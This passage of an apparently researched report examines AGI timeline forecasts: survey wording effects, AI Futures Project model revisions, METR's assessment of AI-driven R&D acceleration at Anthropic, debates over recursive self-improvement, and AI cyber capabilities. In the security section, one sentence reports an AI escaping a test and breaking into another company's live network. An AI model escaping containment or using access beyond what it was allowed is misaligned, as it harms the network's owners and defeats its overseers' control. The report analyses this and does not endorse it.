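| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive capabilities humans have | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

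The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance of no arrival this century lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to about 20% and moves the median date to the late 2050s.

### What counts as arrival

Some of the spread in the table arises because the forecasts refer to different milestones. Legg expects "full AGI", which could devise new scientific theories or compose symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI. Even if he is right about minimal AGI in 2027, someone with a stricter definition might not consider AGI to have arrived until 2033.

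The panel's definition is strict mainly because of the word "every". If there were 200 mainly non-physical occupations, and AI had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have only a 13% chance of meeting it in all of them. Real occupations share many skills, so the true figure would be higher, but the definition still isn't met until AI meets the standard in the hardest occupation. The AI must also be on sale and affordable. A system that a company kept for its own research, or one that cost six times as much as a person, would not count.

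The same panel also forecast how much AI would matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, but it suggests that many experts think AI could transform society before it meets their definition of AGI.

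Definitions do not explain everything, since Erdil and Kokotajlo gave very different odds on the same intelligence explosion by the same date.

### How the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence of a wording effect comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. The team paid participants, and it kept the invitation vague so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to reply. It also randomly assigned different versions of many questions, so the groups who saw each version should have held similar views.

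Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined median was 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median was 2116.

The median date for occupations was 69 years later than the median date for tasks. It should have been no later, since an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do all of them should be able to do the occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the time that economic deployment takes, but the questionnaire told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption. The word "occupation" may have made people picture a surgeon or a teacher and notice more obstacles. Whatever the reason, at least one of the medians can't reflect a considered view of when machines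 will be able to do all human work.

The answers also changed quickly. The 2022 survey, with almost identical questions, gave medians of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The median for tasks came forward by 13 years in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, and showing how widely individual answers vary. Combining them gives a date in between, but it can't establish which group was more accurate.

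Estimates of probability can depend even more on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which people estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered as "1 in X", with the odds of some other events for comparison, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. The effect on AGI dates is probably much smaller, because forecasters rarely deal with such tiny chances, but few of them have checked.

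In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict what share of panelists would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. The institute at first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. The two can differ, because an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 28% of the panel to call it slow. The institute corrected its report, as readers acknowledged in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

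The panel's AGI question is about when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That could be some time after AI first meets the definition, given how people argued over GPT-6 Astra.

The average expert forecast has also changed less over the long run than AI has. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. A short version appeared two years earlier, long before chatbots could hold a conversation. The 2026 panel's median falls at the end of the same decade. The early experts may have been right, or both groups may have chosen a date a few decades away because they had no better basis for a forecast.

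### Forecasts built from models

A forecaster can try to avoid these problems by building a model, but someone still has to choose its inputs. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need and when companies could afford it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, later reviewed her model, and a reader quotes his review in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. According to the review, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the rate she assumed and 243-fold at 200% a year.

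The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than almost anyone, so its history shows how much a careful model's forecasts can change. When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about one future in five would be faster. The group's model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland's median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes that made its forecast too early.

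In December 2025 the group published a new model with later dates, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The model used a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI. Even so, Kokotajlo's median date for it was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

A few months later, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved those medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Some of the change came from new measurements and some from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed AI would need to complete coding tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced this to one year. A threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings. He thought the length of task AI could manage was doubling every four months, so this judgement brought the date forward by about six months.

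In August 2026 the group added a simpler method. It takes *u*, the factor by which AI now speeds up coding, and assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months. If the milestone requires a speed-up of *T*, it arrives after

*d* × log₂((*T* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. These estimates give 21 months, or May 2028. But nobody had measured the current speed-up well. METR had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study it thought was biased downwards, and Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4. The table keeps the speed-up at the milestone at 20 and changes the other inputs.

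| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Coding automated by |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times (top of METR's range) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's employees) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 times | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

All of these inputs had some support, and they give dates two years apart.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave him nearly the same date: this one, one based on revenue, and the older one based on task length. But all three fed into the same underlying model and would share any mistake in it, which made their agreement less reassuring. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues inferred the 1.7-fold speed-up described earlier. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given that a chance below 4%. The group had moved its forecasts to later dates in December 2025 because it expected AI to speed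 up research less, but the speed-up it then inferred was larger than it had expected.

Either something unlikely happened, the estimate of 1.7 is too high, or the model was wrong. The group suspects the model but hasn't firmly concluded which part was wrong. The group now expects the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, whereas in August Kokotajlo gave even odds of its arrival before 2029. The group's methods still give different dates. The old model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the new speed-up, while a projection of researchers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028.

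Other forecasters have revised their dates in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove that the next will go the same way, because a rational forecaster who could predict the direction of their next revision would make it immediately. But it does suggest that the same few pieces of news drive most of the forecasts. When several forecasters shorten their timelines after the same impressive model, their revisions are not independent evidence.

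Kokotajlo's median has moved back and forth by two or three years, which is well within the uncertainty he had already stated. His distribution in early 2026 stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. The revisions are a serious problem only for someone who had planned around the median alone, and they should not discredit forecasting AGI as a whole.

### The record so far

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI in 2050 yet, but people who forecast AGI have often also answered questions about nearer events, some of which can now be scored. The 2022 tournament in which the experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction also asked about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions three of them, which test competition mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts, and both groups underestimated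 progress on all three. AI also won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, sooner than either group expected. The superforecasters had put the chance of that happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts had put it at 8.6%.

The tournament's superforecasters also gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and about a 20% chance by 2050, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom to judge whether it had arrived. In 2026, answers from the panel's superforecasters implied about a 40% chance by 2047. The people and definitions differ, but superforecasters as a group seem to have roughly doubled their estimate in four years, after progress outpaced their short-range forecasts.

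AI researchers were no better at forecasting progress in mathematics. The latest AI Impacts survey, in December 2024, had more than 1,000 respondents. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

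| Forecast | Made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: AI completes 3.4-hour software tasks, with 80% success, by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Experts: 14% on hard competitive programming problems in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030 | August 2025 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
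| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | Not stated | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Most panelists: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Not stated | 5.7% |

All of these forecasts were too low or about to be. The programming result is less dramatic than it seems. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the new model reached 33% by solving five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The mathematics and revenue results don't have this weakness.

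Todd also thinks forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now. That was an easier forecast, since they were predicting little change. It still matters to a planner, because it means people have underestimated what AI can do but not its effect on the whole economy.

Company leaders have tended to err in the other direction, predicting advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad medal had come true on time. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so these aren't a fair sample of what company leaders expect.

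A prediction that misses its date can still be close. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed. But Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). That figure covers only one company, but a delay of about a year fits Todd's finding that leaders' six-month predictions have tended to come true within six to 18 months. Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", which Amodei describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers this unlikely, but gives the company some credit for making a prediction.

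*AI 2027* is unusual because it gives detailed predictions for each stage on the way to AGI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the numbers they could check had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the rapid progress to superintelligence that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, they raised the figure to about 75%, which would move that period to between August 2027 and the end of 2028.

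The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important number, the speed-up AI was giving to research, which was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. The 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centres. By November, Lifland and his colleagues estimated that the same speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI may have gone from far behind to ahead within a year, or the earlier estimates may have been poor. Either way, anyone who had used that number to date AGI early in the year would soon have had to change the date drastically.

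### Whether shorter forecasts are more accurate

If forecasters are bad at dating AGI but good at predicting the next one to three years, a planner should rely on the shorter forecasts. The comparison is unavoidably lopsided because only people who expected AGI very early can have been proved wrong so far. Musk's failed prediction is not evidence about whether a forecast of 2050 is too late.

Measured in years, shorter forecasts have done better. The experts who expected AI to handle 3.4-hour tasks by the end of 2026 were off by several months. Todd's 2030 forecast for FrontierMath was off by more than three years, and the researchers who gave 2054 as the date for solving a famous open problem were off by 28 years. A planner who relies on a forecast for next year will usually be off by fewer years than one who relies on a forecast for mid-century, because a shorter forecast has less room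 to be wrong.

Short-range forecasts have been poor relative to the length of time they covered. The panel predicted that AI would take about eight months to progress from 1.5-hour tasks to 3.4-hour ones, but METR's measurement showed it most of the way there after 18 days. Forecasters don't seem to be more skilled at predicting the next year or two than at predicting longer periods.

The short forecasts are more useful because people can check them and correct the errors they find. Nobody can do this for a forecast of AGI in 2050 until it is too late to matter. Todd found two mistakes in his own short forecasts. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A jump from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a jump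 from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

People also disagree less about specific capabilities than about AGI. The panel's experts and superforecasters were two years apart on eight-hour software tasks. On AGI their medians were only three years apart, but the middle half of the median expert's distribution covered 26 years. Much of that uncertainty is about whether AI will greatly speed up its own development. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the next few years would bring six years' worth of AI advances in two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. Being wrong about this would probably make a forecast of AGI wrong too, but a forecast of software skills in 2027 could still be right.

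AI may soon make short-term forecasts much easier to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions. A ministry could ask an AI system every month to forecast each capability it cares about and check the results, but it would have no comparable way to test the same system's date for AGI.

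In May 2026 AI could complete software tasks of about 3.1 hours with 80% success. Reaching eight hours would take 1.4 more doublings, which would happen by late 2026 with Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, and by April 2027 even if each doubling took eight months. The experts' median of 2030 therefore looks much too late, and a health ministry worried about AI that can work through a long cyberattack should prepare for it sooner. Forecasters who underestimated progress in software and mathematics may also be underestimating progress toward AGI, but the same correction can't be applied to their AGI forecasts, because they may have underestimated only the skills that are easiest to train and test.

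## Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

A forecaster who extrapolates from past progress assumes that AI will keep improving at the same pace. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the forecaster's predicted date for AGI will be too late.

A milestone that needs four more years of progress at the old pace is two years away if the pace has permanently doubled. If the pace starts at twice the old one and doubles again every year, the milestone is about 15 months away. For a milestone that needs 30 years of old-pace progress, a single doubling leaves 15 years, but yearly doublings leave only three and a half. So a one-off speed-up changes little for someone who thinks AGI is far away, but a compounding one could bring AGI soon on nearly everyone's estimate of the progress still needed. The case for planning on AGI within three years depends heavily on whether the speed-up is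 compounding.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

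METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The team was not unanimous, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The public evidence is mostly one index, AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores used to rise by about 15 points a year. Since October 2025 they have risen by about 29 points a year, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that the new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or for how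 METR estimated the difficulty of the questions. Other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa notes that most fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. METR said the difference might be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

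Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic built its model Mythos, and no change in pace before or after it. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

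METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

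A rival explanation, from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, is that Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement in training that OpenAI had made a year earlier. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up then, but it did in late 2025, by about the same factor.

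If so, the 1.9 is real but won't compound, because a company can adopt a training method only once. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits this explanation well, but its guess about October 2026 doesn't. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The public can compare the 1.9 with a published curve, but has to trust METR on much of the reasoning behind the 80%.

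METR disclosed that it had some reason to be tactful, since criticising a company's redactions could lose it future access. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

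### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. That would make a doubling less modest than it may sound when Anthropic's engineers were already producing eight times as much code. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps.

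First, researchers account for only part of AI progress. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find algorithms that use that power better. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, progress from algorithms must triple for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If algorithms supplied two thirds, their contribution must rise to 2.5 times what it was. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it is due to AI.

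Second, finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, with labour and computing power equally important:

*rate of algorithmic progress* = √(*labour* × *computing power for experiments*)

With computing power fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so AI has to multiply labour by 4 to 9 to make progress 2 to 3 times faster.

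Third, researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster research uses them up sooner. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of fast progress, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up of labour to a time warp in which every researcher gets ten days for each day that passes outside. This would help more than hiring ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

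The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows what the first two steps give for different estimates of the overall pace, assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that algorithms used to account for half of all progress.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Labour speed-up if labour and computing power count equally | Labour speed-up if labour counts twice as much |
|---|---|---|
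| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate from AECI) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 18 | 8.6 |

Cotra's best support for a figure near 10 comes from informal Slack emoji polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. Other estimates from 2026 are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published in April, calls even a fourfold speed-up of labour very unlikely. Respondents to a METR survey in May said AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

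The eightfold increase in code can't settle the matter either, because it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated in July that the increase still implied a more than twofold speed-up if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that some of his colleagues disagreed. The range in the table includes both twofold and twelvefold speed-ups, so these reports are compatible with almost any pace that METR considers plausible.

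### From the speed-up to a date

To turn METR's findings into a forecast, the AI Futures Project first estimated how much AI alone had sped up progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, then AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the figure the group uses. In the group's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, AI reaches that point only around April 2027.

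Lifland and colleagues next tried several methods of estimating how far today's AI is from a Superhuman AI Researcher. Such an AI would have to write all the code for a leading company's research and match the best human teams at choosing what to try, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The group calls this second skill "research taste", and it is harder to measure than coding ability.

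| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the group's model many times and keep the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | Median of February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra benchmark point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
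| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date partly because it lets each improvement in AI speed up the next. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of an average researcher in September 2026. The dates moved later when the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May.

A weakness of the filter is that it treats the 1.7 as a fact, when that figure is METR's uncertain measurement multiplied by METR's guess. Suppose METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. If the chance of a speed-up that large started at 4%, the most the model had allowed in August, it should then rise to about 29%, not 100%. The group could fairly reply that the 4% came from a model it no longer trusts.

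The straight-line method is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on what caused the acceleration. It assumes only that progress continues at the recent rate, with no further boost from automation, and it still gives a date in 2027. A planner who accepts the 1.9 figure but doubts the 80% estimate should therefore take 2027 seriously. The method does require a reliable way to convert benchmark progress into research taste, and the sceptics' best evidence concerns that conversion.

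### Whether faster work means faster progress

In September, after Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its research was done by AI, Arvind Narayanan objected that people were conflating several different things. He said that delegating a task is not automating it, that automating tasks is not automating a whole process, that automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress, and that faster progress is not recursive self-improvement. For example, a researcher may ask an AI to run ten experiments overnight and still spend a week working out whether any of the results are worth using.

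Narayanan supports this with what happened in software. In 2025 many people expected that once AI could write nearly all code, output would explode and software engineering would end as a job. AI then came to write nearly all the code at many companies. They still needed engineers, they released software only moderately faster, and it remained unclear whether users were better off. Narayanan expects the same in AI research. He thinks people will hand AI the tasks they can specify clearly and keep the work between those tasks, which nobody can write down. He expects this human bottleneck to remain even if AI does 100% of the tasks, and he welcomes it because it keeps people in control.

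He also notes that science as a whole has, by most measures, been progressing more slowly even though individual researchers have become more productive. AI could make this worse by steering researchers toward similar ideas. A company might not notice the slowdown for years, because it can count its experiments immediately but can recognise true progress only in hindsight.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, partly answers him. METR measured how fast the models themselves were improving, rather than how much code or how many experiments the staff produced, and found that the improvement had sped up, which he had doubted. But METR relied on benchmarks, and it accepts that the link between benchmark scores and broader ability is uncertain and that Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on many of the tests.

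In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared AI's benchmark results with its performance on real work, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He looked at the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long a person would need. For the same models, the estimate from benchmarks was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

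Naam's extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures are about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours looks high, because METR had measured 3.1 hours in May. Doubling every four months would have brought that to about six hours by September, which is still 30 times OpenAI's figure.

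Naam discusses several replies. Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but it has published less data, so he could not test this. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. If 15% were, AI would have to complete 94% of the others to succeed at 80% overall, which could make a capable system look weak. AI can also be bad at long, messy projects and still be improving twice as quickly as before, so a short task length does not rule out a fast pace of improvement.

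His finding about growth is harder to dismiss. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark extrapolation implied. This weakens forecasts that convert benchmark points into the ability to run a research project, including the straight-line method, but it doesn't refute METR's 1.9, which concerns benchmarks at another company.

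### Whether software can keep the feedback going

Even if AI has sped up research this year, the speedup might not last. Ege Erdil told Patel that he doubts better AI can keep speeding up AI research without more chips. He and others call such a feedback loop a "software-only singularity", and it would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stopped.

The main question is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Suppose researchers take six months to double the efficiency of their algorithms. If each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take 27 months. If each takes 120% as long, because good ideas are getting scarcer and researchers have to wait for chips to run experiments, ten doublings take 13 years. The first doubling takes six months in both cases, so fast early progress can't show which case a company is in.

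Cotra's calculation includes both of Erdil's concerns. In her formula, a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the progress if the number of chips stays the same, and her third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. She thinks AI labour may grow quickly enough to overcome both, and that simply extrapolating the acceleration would predict superintelligence within a year. But if labour and chips substitute for each other less easily than her formula assumes, extra labour would soon add very little progress.

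Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel he expected many of AI's present limits, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly once AI had automated the research. That would answer Erdil if the limits come from poor algorithms, but not if they come from a shortage of experiments.

Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he concedes to one reader that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He thinks AI research is an exception because, as in mathematics, a computer can check much of the work. Once AI is good at AI research, he expects it to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would make AI better at everything else too.

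Cindy Wu objected that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to define one that it can't game, and that turning a vague idea like "good judgement" into such a score is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. Improvements found on narrow tests have also spread widely. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

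Wu also argued that progress needs new data, which someone has to produce. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without expertise in any other field, so an AI that could replace them could do it too.

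This answer is good for pretraining but less convincing for later training, where a model may have to practise law or surgery and someone has to judge the results. Tadepalli's doubt about the step from AI research to everything else, described earlier, is about this kind of data. Patel's argument is therefore stronger support for a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving soon than for AI that beats every expert soon afterwards.

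### What would separate the two sides by the end of 2027

Most of these disagreements lead to different predictions for the next year.

| Observation | If AI research is feeding on itself | If the speed-up was a single jump or meets a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gain on AECI over the next year | Well above 29 points | About 29 points or fewer |
| Progress at OpenAI and Google | A second speed-up as their AI agents improve | No second speed-up |
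| Length of task that AI completes inside OpenAI with 80% success | From 12 minutes to over an hour and a half, if it doubles every four months | Still well under an hour |
| Time between generations of models of similar importance | Shorter each time | Roughly constant |
| Pace of progress as AI takes over nearly all research tasks | Rises sharply | Changes little, as Narayanan expects |

The second row is the best test of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI already got its speed-up from reasoning models in 2024, so it can't get the same one again. If its progress accelerates in 2027 without a comparable new training method or a surge in computing power, AI agents would be the most likely cause.

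Some results could mislead. Scores on AECI may flatten even if research is still accelerating, because Anthropic's models have nearly full marks on the underlying benchmarks. Erdil's doubt will be hard to test while companies keep buying chips, since the extra chips could explain a year of fast progress. Testing it would require a company to publish how much its algorithms had improved, holding constant the computing power used for experiments. A deliberate slowdown would make most of the comparisons unreliable.

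The companies hold nearly all of the useful measurements. Naam wants them to compete to publish more, and praises OpenAI for starting to do so. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. Disclosure would let more people judge how METR arrived at its 80% figure, but they might still disagree about it. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen all of it, were also uncertain.

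## How much AI short of AGI changes in one to three years

Anyone who wants to act on the next few years of AI progress, whatever the date of AGI, assumes that AI can have large effects long before it matches people at everything. AI has improved enough since late 2023 to test that assumption. So far the changes are easiest to see in computer security and mathematics and hardest in company accounts.

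### Security

In late 2023, AI models succeeded less than 10% of the time at cyber tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates as apprentice level. Two years later they succeeded about half the time, Computer Weekly reported. AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over two years, the length would grow 8-fold at the slower rate and 34-fold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from spring 2026, then beat both trends.

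ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* points out that the tests cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. The tests also limit how much text a model can process, so a well-funded attacker might achieve more with the same model.

There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI escaped a test and broke into another company's live network, in an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. In October, companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October".

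Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI have started to materialise. But he thinks the strain on emergency cyber teams looks like a sign that the system is working, because more people are finding and repairing flaws. The number of disclosed flaws is therefore a poor measure of damage, but it does show that AI far short of AGI has already changed the work of every large security team.

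### The adaptation buffer

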